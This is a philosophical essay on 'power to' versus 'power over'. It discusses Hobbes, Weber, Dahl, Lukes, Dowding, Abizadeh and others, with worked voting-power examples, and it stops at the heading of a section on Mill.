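# Power To and Power Over: The Distinction and Why Power Over Others Raises Its Own Moral Questions

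## What "power to" and "power over" mean

Power to is an agent's capacity to bring about an outcome, whether or not the outcome affects anyone else. Power over is a relation between agents in which one can control the other's conduct or substantially affect the other's interests, options, beliefs or desires. Writers on politics have used "power" for both since at least the seventeenth century, often without saying which they meant. The difference matters because people judge the two differently. It is usually good news that a woman can do more than she could last year, but if she has gained power over her neighbours, most people want to know more.

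The Oxford English Dictionary records the same split. *Social theory and the problem of power pt 2* (Social Theory Applied, 2013) cites two of its definitions of power, one as the ability to do or effect something and the other as control or command over others. The two overlap, since the first also covers acting "upon a person or thing".

### Three cases

Someone who can lift a boulder has the power to bring about an outcome, and a full description of that power need not mention anyone else. The political theorist Hanna Pitkin wrote of such cases, in a passage that Social Theory Applied reproduces, that a man may have power to accomplish something by himself and that this power is not relational at all. It will involve other people if the action is social or political, but it need not.

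The political philosopher Arash Abizadeh (2025), in *Elicitory Structural Power and Agential Power*, thinks that even lifting a boulder depends on other people. In any society, a person can lift boulders partly because others do not stop her, and whether they stop her may depend on whose land the boulder lies on. That seems right, but it does not make this a case of power over others. She relies on other people to leave her alone, but she still cannot make any of them do anything.

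"Power to" is followed by a verb, and "power over" by a person. Both descriptions apply to a manager who can dismiss an employee. She has the power to dismiss him because she can end his employment. She also has power over him because he would lose his income, and since he knows this, she can probably get him to stay late on a Friday. The same job may give her the power to reorder office stationery, which gives her no power over anyone.

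When neighbours can build a bridge only by working together, the group has the power to build it, though no single neighbour does. Each neighbour has what theorists call power with, the capacity to bring about an outcome with the help of others. Hannah Arendt came close to reserving the word "power" for this alone. The philosopher Amy Allen distinguishes power over, power to and power with. *Reconceptualizing solidarity as power from below* adopts her scheme and treats the three as facets of power that presuppose one another, so a case may not fit neatly under just one. For example, if one neighbour owns the only crane for miles, the bridge is still a joint project, but she also has power over the others because she can set the terms for using it.

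### Two traditions

*The Grammar of Social Power* (Abizadeh 2023) identifies two rival conceptions of power in modern political thought. One treats power as a relation between an agent and outcomes, the other as an unequal relation between agents. Abizadeh finds it ironic that Thomas Hobbes gave an early statement of both.

The better-known statement opens the tenth chapter of *Leviathan* (1651), where Hobbes defines a man's power as his "present means, to obtain some future apparent Good". The means may be natural, such as strength, prudence or eloquence, or they may be instruments acquired through these or through luck, such as riches, reputation and friends. Hobbes adds that having servants and having friends are both power, because both are "strengths united". A servant works under command and a friend helps willingly, so in later vocabulary the servant illustrates power over and the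 friend illustrates power with. Both fit Hobbes's definition because both give a man more means to his ends. James Read (1991) points out in *Thomas Hobbes* that nothing in this definition requires one person's gain in power to be another's loss, and that a person could in principle obtain goods through solitary activities that affect nobody else.

Hobbes's other statement comes from the *Elements of Law*, written in 1640. He reasons that because one man's power resists and hinders the effects of another's, what counts as power is only the "excess" of one man's power over another's. Equal powers, when opposed, destroy each other. If two equally strong people push on a door from opposite sides, neither has any power by this definition while they keep pushing, though each may have considerable means by the *Leviathan* definition, at least for other purposes.

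Read explains the comparative formula partly by what Hobbes called the state of nature, life without a government. Nobody there can trust anyone else, so each person has to act as if every gain by someone else were a loss to himself. Read recognizes that this cannot be the whole explanation, because Hobbes still describes power in relative terms after a sovereign has made trust possible.

The 1640 sentence may also be limited evidence of what Hobbes meant by "power". In *Hobbes and the Question of Power*, Sandra Field (2014) observes that elsewhere in the *Elements* Hobbes mostly uses the word for a person's faculties of body and mind. He speaks of people as having equal power, though if power were strictly comparative, equals would have none. He defines glory as a feeling of one's own power above a rival's, which would be odd if power already meant superiority. In Field's example of a race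 for an apple, the slower runner still has speed, even though it gets him nothing. On her reading, what people's powers achieve depends on how they compare with others' powers, but the comparison is not part of what power is.

The faster runner wins the apple, but her speed alone does not let her tell the loser what to do. Having more strength than a rival therefore does not amount to controlling that rival, and the 1640 sentence is at best a distant precursor of the idea of power over.

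Max Weber and Robert Dahl gave more recent accounts of power over. In *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization*, Weber (1922) defined power as the probability that a person in a social relationship can "carry out his own will despite resistance", whatever that probability rests on. Weber's German word for the probability was *Chance*, and Andreas Anter, in *Power and Rulership in Max Weber*, infers that power comes in degrees, with no sharp line between the powerful and the powerless. Weber himself thought the concept too shapeless to be of much use to sociology, since almost any personal quality or circumstance might enable someone to impose his will. He preferred a narrower concept, *Herrschaft*, the probability that a given group of people will obey a command with a given content. A manager has this kind of power too, since Weber considered an employer's authority over a worker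 real even though it began in a formally free contract.

Weber's definition of power refers to resistance but does not contain the word "over". Niko Kolodny (2023), in *Partners and Patients*, nevertheless traces to Weber both the view that all social power (the power an agent has through relations with other agents) is power to overcome resistance and the view that all social power is power over others. Abizadeh believes that many later writers have conflated these two views.

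Dahl, an American political scientist, focused on power over others. In *The Concept of Power* (1957), he imagines standing on a street corner and commanding drivers to keep to the right side of the road, which they do, as they would have done anyway. A policeman then stands at an intersection where most cars go straight ahead and orders them to turn, and they turn. The policeman has power over the drivers and Dahl does not, because on Dahl's intuitive definition, A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do something B would not otherwise do.

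He then turned the definition into arithmetic. Suppose that the chance of a student, Jones, reading a certain book over the holidays is 1 in 100, and that it stays at 1 in 100 if Dahl politely asks him to read it. If Dahl threatens to fail him, the chance rises to 99 in 100. The amount of power, which Dahl writes as M, is the difference that the act makes to the probability of the response:

M = P(Jones reads, given the threat) − P(Jones reads, given no threat) = 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98

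M is zero for the polite request. Dahl's power over Jones is therefore always relative to a particular means and a particular response. Dahl calls his right to fail students in his course the base of this power. Whether a change in behaviour is the right thing to measure is a further question, and critics have found many faults in the definition.

An argument against this view comes from the word's etymology. Pitkin notes that "power" is related to the French *pouvoir* and the Latin *potere*, both meaning to be able. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Power* (2005) quotes her conclusion: "Power is capacity, potential, ability, or wherewithal." In Portuguese, *poder* is still both the noun "power" and the verb "to be able to". This makes it likely that talk of ability is not a late or loose extension of talk about rulers, but it cannot show that "power over"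 now means only a certain kind of ability. Pitkin did not think it showed this. She held that people build up the concept of power from the different expressions in which they use the word, so the idea in "power to" may differ significantly from the idea in "power over".

### Having power and exercising it

If power is a capacity, a person can have it without using it. Robert Vinten (2025), in *Power*, illustrates this with the philosopher Peter Hacker's example that nearly everyone is able to kill another human being, but few ever do. David Hume, however, thought the distinction between having a power and using it had no foundation, and Michel Foucault wrote that power exists only when someone puts it into action.

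Miranda Fricker's example of a traffic warden is a good reply to Foucault. Motorists mostly keep off the double yellow lines even on a day when the warden writes no tickets, because she could write one. The example also helps answer the political scientist Nelson Polsby, who asked in 1963 how anybody could tell that an actor is powerful except by observing events in which the power shows itself. Where people park is evidence of the warden's power even when she fines nobody.

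The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents Weber and Dahl as defining power by its exercise. This fits their methods better than their definitions. Weber wrote of the probability of being in a position to do something, and Dahl's 0.98 would still describe his power in a year when he threatened nobody. Vinten reports that the disagreement has largely faded, and that most theorists now think an agent can have power without using it.

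John Stuart Mill's marriage shows why it matters whether power over another person is a capacity or exists only when it is exercised. Victorian law gave Mill extensive power over his wife. He thought this power unjust and deplored having it, but he could not give it up unless the law changed. Abizadeh argues that Mill still had the power, because he could have got his way if he had wanted to. If power existed only when exercised, a husband who never used his legal privileges would have no power over his wife for her to complain about, but if it is a capacity, she may have a complaint against the arrangement however well he behaves.

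### What the words leave open

Whether the manager has power over the employee depends on what "power over" means and on some facts about the firm, and can be settled without answering the moral question of whether it is bad that she has it. Weber kept the two questions apart, and Abizadeh insists on doing so, since power over someone is not inherently wrong and the person subject to it may even welcome it.

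Some writers build a moral judgment into these terms. In 1974 Steven Lukes held that the whole debate rested on one conception, that exercising power over people means affecting them in ways that go against their interests. This makes harm part of the definition. He later accepted that some power over others is harmless or beneficial. *Conversation analysis and power* reports a common usage in which "power over" is mostly a synonym for domination, while "power to" counts as legitimate in itself. This usage settles the moral question by definition, and probably gets it wrong for both terms. A father who can stop his small daughter from running into the road has power over her without dominating her, and a man with access to a reservoir may have the power to poison a town.

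A presumptive objection is a moral reason against something that counts even when other reasons outweigh it. Philosophers also call such a reason "pro tanto". Suppose a man breaks a promise to meet a friend because he stops to drive an injured stranger to hospital. He acts rightly, but the promise still counts, so he owes his friend a call and perhaps an apology. An objection to the manager's power could work the same way. The firm may need someone who can dismiss people, and that may be reason enough to let her do it. But if the objection is real, it is still a reason to look for an arrangement that gives her less power, or restricts how she can use it, without sacrificing too much else. Saying that power over others is presumptively objectionable is therefore much weaker than saying that nobody should have any.

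Philosophers disagree about whether "power to" and "power over" are two concepts or one. Allen, and Lukes in his later work, treat "power over" as one kind of capacity, the capacity to impose one's will on others. Pitkin and Thomas Wartenberg think they are fundamentally different concepts. Pamela Pansardi's *Power to and power over* (2012) argues that "power to" also refers to social relations, so the two expressions refer to aspects of a single concept of social power.

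This dispute cannot by itself settle whether power over others calls for a justification that power to does not. Even if power over is a kind of power to, it might still raise moral problems of its own, just as lying is a kind of speaking but needs a justification that speaking in general does not.

In *Automatic Authorities*, Seth Lazar (2024), a philosopher writing about the power that people exercise through automated systems, holds that power over others raises "somewhat distinctive" moral questions. He thinks that more power to do harmless things is generally an unalloyed good. The remaining questions about "power to" are who gets how much of it and how to avoid increasing people's power to do harm. Lazar thinks that theories of distributive justice, which concern how society's benefits and burdens are shared, already have concepts for these questions.

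A sceptic could reply that the argument depends mostly on the word "harmless". If the only thing wrong with the manager's position is that she might dismiss people unfairly, then her power to harm needs watching, and power over needs no separate treatment. Lazar's claim is hardest to reject in a case like Mill's, where the husband has no wish to use his power but the wife could still reasonably want him not to have it.

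## Power to: ability, opportunity and luck

How much "power to" a person has depends on what counts as bringing about an outcome and on the conditions in which she must be able to do it. The political philosopher Peter Morriss addressed both questions in his 1987 book *Power: A Philosophical Analysis*, and many later writers start from his answers. He defines power as the capacity to effect outcomes.

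It matters whether power is defined as the ability to affect something, which is to make some difference to it, or to effect something, which is to accomplish it. Abizadeh borrows one of Morriss's examples, in which a man pulls out his wallet to give alms and a thief robs him. The man helped to cause the robbery, since it would not have happened if he had left the wallet in his pocket, but he did not exercise any power in getting robbed. If he were instead an undercover police officer who wanted the thief to try to rob him, the same gesture with the same result would be an exercise of power, because he would have accomplished what he wanted.

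Morriss treats power as a disposition, like the fragility of a glass that would break if somebody dropped it. Parietti (2015), in *On the Concept of Power*, objects that defining power as what a person can do is circular, because "can" already means "has the power to", and that replacing "can" with "capacity" or "ability" does not help. This seems right as a point about definitions. But most people understand "can" well enough, and they disagree about whether particular people have power in particular situations. It helps in such disagreements to know that the answer depends on what would happen if those people acted. Parietti anticipates this reply and finds it too easy, since it leaves out whatever makes political power different from the power of an engine.

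### A cook without food

Suppose a trained cook comes home to an empty kitchen after the shops have closed. Morriss would say that she has the ability to make an omelette but not the ableness. Ability is what a person could do in suitable conditions, and ableness is what she can do in the actual conditions. Her flatmate keeps a box of eggs in his room but has never learned to cook. He has the opportunity without the ability, so he lacks ableness too.

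Pansardi points out in *Power to and power over* that ability and ableness are both kinds of potential power, so a cook with eggs has both even if she decides to read a book instead. The distinction between them is therefore different from the distinction between having power and using it, though the two are easy to confuse.

Whether ability or ableness matters depends on why one is asking. A restaurant owner who is hiring wants to know about a cook's ability. A hungry guest cares about her ableness, and so does anyone deciding whether to blame her for sending the guest to bed without supper. She can also lose ableness because of other people's decisions. If her landlord raises the rent and she has no money left for food, she still has the ability to cook a meal but is no longer able to provide one. Pansardi concludes that ableness is already a form of social power, though Morriss, in *A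 response to Pamela Pansardi*, still thinks he needs both terms.

*Ableness and ability*, by the political scientist Keith Dowding (1990), argues that the distinction fails. Dowding considers the pivotal voter in a committee, whose vote decides the outcome given how everyone else is voting. The political philosopher Brian Barry had held that she has power as ableness but not as ability, since she has one vote like everyone else and the others happen to have split evenly this time. Dowding replied that she has neither. In his view, she is pivotal only because of the chance ordering of all the members' preferences, and she has a resource that she can use powerfully when the conditions are right.

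It is hard to see why chance should make this difference. If a neighbour happens to leave a dozen eggs on the cook's doorstep, the cook is lucky to get them, but she can now make an omelette. Likewise, a committee member may be lucky that the others have split, but she can still decide the vote.

By *Power, Capability and Ableness* (2008), Dowding was calling the distinction important. He also defended reducing people's power to their resources, which Morriss had condemned as the "vehicle fallacy". Dowding thinks this is no fallacy as long as one measures the resources relative to what others have. Ten thousand pounds gives a bidder a good deal of power at a village auction, but very little if everyone else in the room has brought a million.

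### Getting what one wants without trying

In 1980 Barry asked in the title of an article whether it is better to be powerful or lucky. Lukes and Haglund (2005), in *Power and Luck*, set out the definitions he used. Luck is the probability of getting what you want without trying. Decisiveness is the increase in that probability if you do try. For someone who tries, then, the chance of success is the sum of the two:

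success = luck + decisiveness

Power is the ability to change outcomes in the direction one wants. The more opposition a person could overcome, the more power she has, even if she never meets any. Lukes and Haglund give the example of Mexico and Costa Rica. If Mexico's interests coincide with those of the United States more often than Costa Rica's do, Mexico will get its way more often, but this makes it luckier, not more powerful.

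A very small election shows how far success and power can come apart. Anna, Ben and Carla vote yes or no on a proposal, and the majority wins. Each of them makes up their mind independently, with an even chance of favouring either side. From Anna's point of view, Ben and Carla both agree with her a quarter of the time, both disagree with her a quarter of the time, and split the other half of the time. When they split, her vote decides. When they both agree with her she wins, but she would have won anyway. So:

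P(Anna is decisive) = 1/2

P(Anna gets her preferred result) = 1/2 + 1/4 = 3/4

Judging Anna's power by how often she gets her way would overstate it. The same measure would overstate an onlooker's power even more, because he has no vote but still gets the result he prefers half the time.

The first of these figures is what political scientists call the Penrose–Banzhaf measure. Ingham and Kolodny (2023), in *Is One More Powerful with Numbers on One's Side?*, define it as a voter's probability of casting a decisive vote if all the others vote independently and are equally likely to vote either way. A vote is decisive if switching it would switch the result. Barry's "decisiveness" is slightly different because he compares trying with not trying. Suppose Anna stays at home and a coin toss settles any tie between Ben and Carla. She then gets her preferred result with probability 1/4 + 1/4 = 1/2,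 which is her luck. Voting raises that probability to 3/4, so her decisiveness in Barry's sense is 1/4. The Penrose–Banzhaf figure is twice as large because it compares voting for what she wants with voting against it.

The gap between success and decisiveness widens when people tend to agree. If Ben and Carla always want what Anna wants, she always gets her way, but her vote never makes a difference. Klößner studies elections with correlated votes and finds that the voting rule matters even to a powerless voter, who is best off when the others decide by simple majority.

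Dowding defines power as the probability of getting what you want if you act, across all the possible situations that differ from the actual one only in what everyone else prefers. On this definition, Anna's luck and decisiveness change when Ben and Carla change their minds, but her power stays the same. This avoids the odd conclusion that Anna loses her power whenever her friends come to agree with her.

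### Lukes's criticism

Dowding thinks that whole groups can be lucky in Barry's sense. They get what they want without having to act, because of the way their society works, and he calls this "systematic luck". His main example is the owners of capital. The costs of moving to a socialist economy are too high for governments that must face the voters every few years, so capitalists can usually rely on politicians to leave capitalism alone. Dowding says capitalists may also be powerful, but that is a separate question, which depends on whether they can respond when somebody challenges their interests, as people who are merely lucky cannot. He wants to prevent what he calls the "blame fallacy", the inference that because some people are powerless, others must be keeping them that way.

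Lukes and Haglund agree that nobody should assume that the powerful are behind every bad outcome, or that people who benefit from something must have had the power to bring it about. But they think "systematic luck" is a bad description of capitalists. A government's chances of re-election depend heavily on what investors do, so capitalists constrain politicians just by carrying on their ordinary business. Some of them were no doubt lucky to be born rich, but luck can put a person in a position that gives her power.

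Lukes and Haglund also object that luck explains nothing. Attributing an advantage to chance or fate leaves its source unexplained, and they believe the source can usually be identified. Income distribution and welfare provision in the Scandinavian countries differ from those in other capitalist countries, and they take this as evidence that political choices determine how much power capitalists have. They make the same objection about bad luck. Dowding attributes a group's failure to organize partly to features of the group itself, such as how well its members recognize a common interest. Lukes and Haglund answer that American workers find it hard to form unions partly because companies can punish those who try, and face only mild penalties when they break the law to do it.

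Dowding has a partial reply to the charge that luck explains nothing. In a note to his 2008 article, he says that systematic luck consists in the convergence or divergence of different people's preferences, and that other features of society can help explain why they converge. So he can look for an explanation of the capitalists' good fortune. But he may well find that some of the causes are earlier uses of power, as Lukes and Haglund suspected.

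The underlying disagreement is about what it takes to use power. Lukes and Haglund accuse Dowding of recognizing it only where someone acts deliberately and positively to get what he wants. Investors who move their money may put people they have never heard of out of work. The United States showed its power by not ratifying the Kyoto Protocol on climate change. A judge sentencing a defendant plainly has power, even though he is supposed to ignore his own wishes. These are good counterexamples to a narrow definition, though none is quite a case of getting one's way without doing anything. The investors acted, and the American government decided to stay out.

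Lukes and Haglund are less helpful on how to tell the powerful from those who merely benefit. They define power as being capable of, and responsible for, affecting other people's interests. To apply this definition, we must first decide who is responsible for what, and people with different politics will decide differently. Lukes and Haglund accept this because they believe no definition of power is morally neutral.

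### The godfather who says nothing

Abizadeh offers a more definite way to draw the line, by means of three tests.

The welcome test requires that the agent favour the outcome. We can apply it after the event by asking whether she did favour the outcome, or beforehand by asking whether it would happen if she were to favour it. A would-be leader who orders a crowd to march and gets a loud refusal fails this test, because she caused the refusal but did not favour it.

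The intentional action test requires that the outcome come about through something the agent intentionally does. The linkage test connects the other two tests by requiring that her favouring the outcome help explain the intention she acts on.

An outcome can pass all three tests even if the agent did not intend it. Abizadeh imagines a film producer who uses his control over actresses' careers to coerce them into sex. As a result, people on his sets become afraid to question his artistic judgment, and years later he goes to prison. He intended neither result. The deference passes because he liked it, and because the general taste for subordinating women that made him like it also explains why he coerced the actresses. Prison fails the welcome test. Abizadeh therefore says that the producer exercised power in bringing about the deference but merely caused his own imprisonment.

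Abizadeh calls power that meets all three tests "agential" power. He also claims, controversially, that there is "elicitory" power, which has to meet only the welcome test, in both its versions. For example, a mafia godfather has henchmen who know him so well that they carry out his wishes before he expresses them. When a police officer starts building a case against him, they kill the officer without mentioning the officer to him, though he would have wanted it done if he had known. The godfather did nothing, so the killing fails the intentional action test. Barry's definitions would make him lucky, since he got what he wanted without trying. But other gangsters have to plead and bribe for the same service, and they would surely say that he is more powerful than they are.

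One might object that the henchmen serve the godfather because they fear his revenge, and taking revenge is an intentional action. Abizadeh answers that they would serve him just the same if he had no means of revenge and they only believed that he did. Some godfathers are not feared at all. A figurehead may be unable to punish his men, who serve him because rival gangs would destroy them all if he fell, and because they need somebody's wishes to coordinate on. Another godfather may be old and bedridden, but his followers have served him for so long that they cannot imagine any other life.

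Gilabert's *A Broad Definition of Agential Power* ties power to the will by saying that agents have power over an outcome to the extent that they can voluntarily determine whether it occurs. An ordinary godfather therefore has a great deal of power, because he could always speak up. But he has no power over the killing of an officer he has never heard of until someone tells him about it. In Morriss's terms, he has the ability to call off the killing, but he lacks the ableness while he doesn't know about it. A critic of Abizadeh could reasonably conclude that the godfather's real power is his power to give orders, which he usually doesn't need to use because his men act without them.

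That answer does not work for people who have nobody to command. Abizadeh describes a society in which most people notice how light-skinned people wish to be treated and try to oblige them. A dark-skinned man buys and applies skin-lightening cream and begins to get the same treatment. He has exercised power by anyone's definition, since he acted to get a result and got it. But he has only imitated, with effort and expense, an advantage that his light-skinned neighbours have without doing anything. It would be strange to say that he has power in this respect and they do not. Abizadeh calls their power "structural power", meaning elicitory power that people have because of their position in a social structure.

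A person can still benefit without having power. Someone whose town has a reliable water system gets clean water every day, as she wishes. If she wanted kombucha instead, water would still come out of the tap, so she is well served but has no power here. Abizadeh thus keeps something like Barry's distinction between power and good fortune, but it now depends on whether outcomes would change if the person's preferences did, and no longer on whether she tries to affect them.

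Abizadeh takes this a step further, but the step is doubtful. A small business owner has to stay where he is for family reasons, whatever the tax rate. Hundreds of other owners would leave if taxes went up, so the government keeps taxes low. The immobile owner's preferences influence no one, but Abizadeh holds that this owner still has power, because the results vary systematically with what he wants. If small businesses came to depend on an educated workforce, all the owners, including him, would prefer higher taxes to pay for schools, and the government would raise taxes.

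Ingham and Kolodny had already objected to a similar argument of Abizadeh's about voting. They imagine 2,000,001 white voters who always vote for white supremacy and 1,000,000 black voters who always vote against it. No single vote is ever decisive, so on the Penrose–Banzhaf view a black voter is no less powerful than a white one, only less lucky. Abizadeh had argued that each white voter is more powerful, because if he voted differently the other whites would probably be doing so too. Ingham and Kolodny reply that this changes the white voter's past along with his vote, when we should ask what would happen if he alone voted differently and everything up to that moment stayed the same. They compare the white voter to Jones, who prays for rain on exactly those mornings when the newspaper forecasts it. If Jones had not prayed, it would have been because no rain was forecast, and it would probably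 have stayed dry, but that does not mean he can make it rain.

The immobile owner looks much like Jones. If he alone wanted higher taxes, and the mobile owners still wanted low ones, taxes would stay low. Abizadeh could reply that the owners' wishes match because they share an economic position, not by coincidence. But that only explains why the immobile owner's luck is dependable, which is what Dowding meant by "systematic". The godfather and the light-skinned neighbours are stronger examples of power. The godfather's men, for instance, would act differently if he alone wanted something different.

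### Who is powerful, and who is responsible

Morriss thought people need a concept of power to work out how to get things done, to assign responsibility and blame, and to appraise a society. Whether the silent godfather counts as powerful matters for all three purposes. Anyone who wants the killings to stop has a practical reason to try to change his mind, even though he never gives an order.

Blame is harder to settle. In *The Uses of ‘Power’* (1988), a review of Morriss's book, Barry insisted on separating people who exercise power from "the passive beneficiaries of the activities of others". One reason to separate them is the common belief that people are responsible only for their choices and the consequences. Abizadeh thinks ordinary life contradicts this belief, since people resent a friend who keeps forgetting their birthday or who lets slip a contempt he never chose to feel. Abizadeh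 considers such blame fair when the attitude depends on the person's own judgment of what matters, as a wish to see a police officer dead does.

This removes an obstacle to calling the godfather powerful, but it does not show that he is, since one can blame a man for a murderous wish even if nobody would ever act on it. Abizadeh more usefully suggests that different kinds of power call for different responses. Those whose preferences help to produce an outcome may owe others a justification or an apology, and may deserve social disapproval, but perhaps not legal punishment, since they did not choose anything. The immobile business owner is probably not a proper target of resentment, though others might still ask him to help change the arrangement. Clarissa Hayward and Steven Lukes disagree about how power relates to social structure, but they agree in *nobody to shoot* (2012) that more than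 one form of responsibility is relevant. If so, Dowding's "blame fallacy" is a warning against one kind of accusation, and people who benefit from an unjust arrangement may have duties to change it even if they are not to blame.

Whether an advantage counts as "luck" or "power" can affect how we appraise a society. Someone who thinks that citizens should have equal political power might overlook the advantages of capitalists, or of light-skinned people, if these were only a kind of luck, but if they are structural power, political equality may require doing something about them. Structural power need not be bad, and everyone can have it. Abizadeh's example is a society where people reliably offer their seats to anyone in physical difficulty, so that a man with a bad leg can get on a crowded bus and sit down without having to ask.

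## Power over: what it takes to have another person in one's power

The man with the bad leg can count on getting a seat, but it would be odd to say that he has the other passengers in his power. They give up a little comfort for him, and he probably couldn't get them to do much else. Philosophers and political scientists disagree about what more it would take for one person, A, to have another, B, in his power. Some look at whether A can change what B does, others at whether A can change how B's life goes or what B thinks, and some add that the change must be bad for B.

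### Four definitions, four cases

For Dahl, A has power over B if A can get B to do something B would not otherwise do. *Decisions and Nondecisions* (Bachrach and Baratz 1963) sets stricter conditions. A and B must be in conflict, and B must comply because he fears that A will otherwise deprive him of something he values more than getting his way. In Lukes's *Power: A Radical View* (1974), A exercises power over B when A affects B in a way contrary to B's interests. Lazar starts from Dahl's idea but ends with a wider one, that A has power over B when A can significantly affect B's interests, options, beliefs and desires.

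In Lazar's example, Alice wants Bob to hand over his firm's secrets. She might break his arm, threaten to have it broken unless he talks, or show him honest evidence that disclosure would benefit society. The almsgiver whose wallet attracts a thief is a fourth case.

| | Dahl | Bachrach and Baratz | Lukes in 1974 | Lazar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice breaks Bob's arm | Only if it changes what Bob does | No, this is force | Yes | Yes |
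| Alice threatens Bob and he talks | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Alice persuades Bob with honest evidence | Yes | No | "Both yes and no" | Yes |
| The almsgiver's wallet attracts a thief | Yes | No | Only if the thief comes to harm | Yes, taken literally |

Dahl's definition is too narrow for the broken arm because it covers only power over what people do. Bob will no doubt type less for a few weeks, but that is hardly why the injury matters. A patient under anaesthetic does nothing, yet she is about as completely in the surgeon's power as anyone could be.

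Bachrach and Baratz deliberately exclude the broken arm. If a robber says "your money or your life" and his victim hands over the money, the robber has exercised power. If he has to kill the victim to get it, he has used force, which they regard as an admission of defeat. President Truman suffered such a defeat in 1951, when he dismissed General MacArthur because he could not get MacArthur to accept a negotiated settlement in Korea. The philosopher Rainer Forst also excludes physical force, since he thinks power works by influencing the reasons on which people act. Gilabert replies that a threat of death or prison works only if the victim believes that the person making it has the power to carry it out. He adds that dictators sometimes acquire weapons to get rid of dissidents, whether or not this frightens anyone else. Bachrach and Baratz are right that a dead victim has not complied, but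 someone who asks whether Bob is in Alice's power usually also wants to know what harm she could do to him without his compliance.

All four definitions count the threat, but Dahl's has a problem if Bob receives two. Suppose Alice and another rival threaten him separately, and either threat would be enough to make him talk. Given one threat, the other makes no difference to the probability that he talks, so by Dahl's measure neither Alice nor the other rival has power over him. Lukes noticed this problem and said that both exercise power, though neither makes a difference to the result. In Abizadeh's version, three assassins push a car with a man tied up in the trunk over a cliff, and any two of them would have been strong enough. He concludes that the words "would not otherwise do" leave out power that people exercise together. Gilabert suggests requiring only that the outcome would not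 otherwise have come about in exactly the same way. This gives the right answer about Alice, but it is a weak requirement, since almost anything a person does affects exactly how things come about.

Bachrach and Baratz face a related problem in one of their own examples. An armed sentry orders a man in uniform to halt or be shot. The man halts, but only because he is a trained soldier who believes in obeying sentries. Bachrach and Baratz deny that the sentry exerted power, because the soldier would have stopped for an unarmed sentry too. They may be right about what the sentry did, but he would have shot the soldier for walking on, so the soldier was in his power the whole time. Bachrach and Baratz cannot say this, because they hold that nobody can possess power.

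Honest persuasion is harder to classify. Lazar counts it as power over another person because Alice changes Bob's beliefs and desires when she persuades him. Lukes was torn and saw no way to resolve the question. Alice causes Bob to change course, but Bob accepts her reasons for himself, so one could equally say that the reasons changed his mind.

It may help to ask, as Abizadeh does in the welcome test, what would have happened if Alice had wanted something else. If the evidence favours disclosure, she can use it to get Bob to talk but not to keep him quiet. But if Bob believes whatever his doctor tells him, she could get him to take a pill or to stop taking it, and she has this ability even if she never lies. Bob is therefore in his doctor's power in a way that he is not in Alice's. Lazar's definition is too wide if it counts every good argument as power over the listener. But he is right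 to include beliefs, because someone who decides which evidence Bob sees can strongly influence him without saying anything false.

The almsgiver also shows that some definitions are too wide because they count unintended effects as power. Dahl's measure ignores what A intends, so if the chance of a robbery is 60% when the almsgiver takes out his wallet and zero when he doesn't, he has 0.6 of power over the thief. Dahl accepted results of this kind, saying that a father whose requests to mow the lawn always send his son off swimming has "a curious kind of negative power" over him. On Lukes's definition, the almsgiver has no power over the thief at first, since the thief has gained a wallet. But if the police then catch the thief, the almsgiver has affected him in a manner contrary to his interests. Lukes allows people to exercise power without realizing it, so his definition would then also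 wrongly give the almsgiver power over the thief.

Requiring that A favour the outcome deals with both the almsgiver and the father. Another of the sentry's visitors wants to die and ignores the order so that the sentry will shoot him. Under this requirement, he still counts as having power over the sentry. Bachrach and Baratz say that he did exercise power, since the sentry would have faced dishonour and prison for letting him pass. The case is strange, but they seem to be right.

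### Issues that never come up

In the 1950s Dahl studied who got their way in New Haven on urban redevelopment, public education and political nominations. Different people prevailed on different issues, so he concluded that no single elite ran the city. Lukes calls this approach the one-dimensional view of power, because researchers who take it look for power only in decisions that people openly disagree about.

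Bachrach and Baratz objected that this misses what they called nondecision-making, the practice of limiting decisions to "safe" issues by manipulating a community's values, myths, institutions and procedures. Landlords who can keep rent control off the council's agenda never have to win a vote on it, so a researcher who counts votes will not notice their power. Lukes called this the two-dimensional view and thought it did not go far enough either. Bachrach and Baratz still looked for grievances, open or hidden, and if they found none they presumed that everyone agreed. But tenants who have grown up believing that landlords ought to set the rent will have no grievance. Lukes asked whether getting other people to have the desires you want them to have is not "the supreme exercise of power". His own view, which he called three-dimensional, includes this kind of power.

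His main evidence came from Matthew Crenson's 1971 study of air pollution. Gary and East Chicago, neighbouring cities in Indiana, were equally polluted and had similar populations. East Chicago acted to clean its air in 1949, but Gary waited until 1962. East Chicago had several steel companies, whereas US Steel had built Gary and dominated it. One campaigner recalled that the company's executives would agree that pollution was terrible but do nothing to support or oppose action. Crenson thought the company's reputation for power was enough to keep the issue from coming up. He then compared interviews with political leaders in 51 cities and found that the pollution issue tended not to flourish where industry was reputed to be powerful.

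This is fairly good evidence that a company can keep an issue off the agenda without doing anything. Gary also had a strong party organization, which East Chicago lacked, but the larger comparison makes it less likely that the two cities differed only by accident. The study is much weaker evidence that anyone shaped people's desires. The residents of Gary presumably never wanted to breathe dirty air, and they may have kept quiet because they thought complaining was useless. Lukes placed the study on the border between the second view and the third.

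Polsby objected to the third view in particular because it lets an analyst decide what people's "real" interests are and accuse them of false consciousness whenever they disagree with him. Lukes answered that we can look at what people do when the power over them weakens or a way out appears. In India, for example, large numbers of Untouchables converted to Islam, Christianity and Buddhism, which proclaimed equality and offered an escape from caste. He took this to support the claim that they had accepted their low status because of power. The conversions do suggest that any acceptance was less than wholehearted. But James Scott, whose work Lukes discusses in the second edition, argues that subordinate people resist all the time and mostly hide it. The conversions fit Scott's view at least as well, since someone who had secretly hated the caste system for years would also leave it at the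 first opportunity.

Dahl's definition is compatible with all of this because, as Lukes points out, it doesn't mention open conflict. If US Steel's reputation stopped the council from acting, the company got the council to do something it would not otherwise have done. Anyone who gets Bob to act differently by changing what he wants also meets the definition. The three views disagree more about where a researcher should look for power than about what it is.

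In 2005 Lukes called his earlier definition of power "a mistake" because it described the exercise of power, whereas power is a capacity that its holder may never need to exercise. He had also come to accept that people can be powerful by serving other people's interests, and that domination, his real subject in 1974, is only one kind of power.

The second correction removes an awkward result of Lukes's 1974 view. He had considered a case where A overrides B's wishes for the sake of B's real interests, and was inclined to say that A has power over B only until B recognizes those interests, at which point the power "is self-annihilating". On this view, a teacher who makes a reluctant boy practise the piano loses her power over him when he becomes glad of the practice, even if she could still keep him in after school. Lukes also admitted that he had written as if each person had a single set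 of interests. The boy has an interest both in playing well and in having his afternoon free, so an order to practise can be good for him in one way and bad in another.

### Mill's unwanted power

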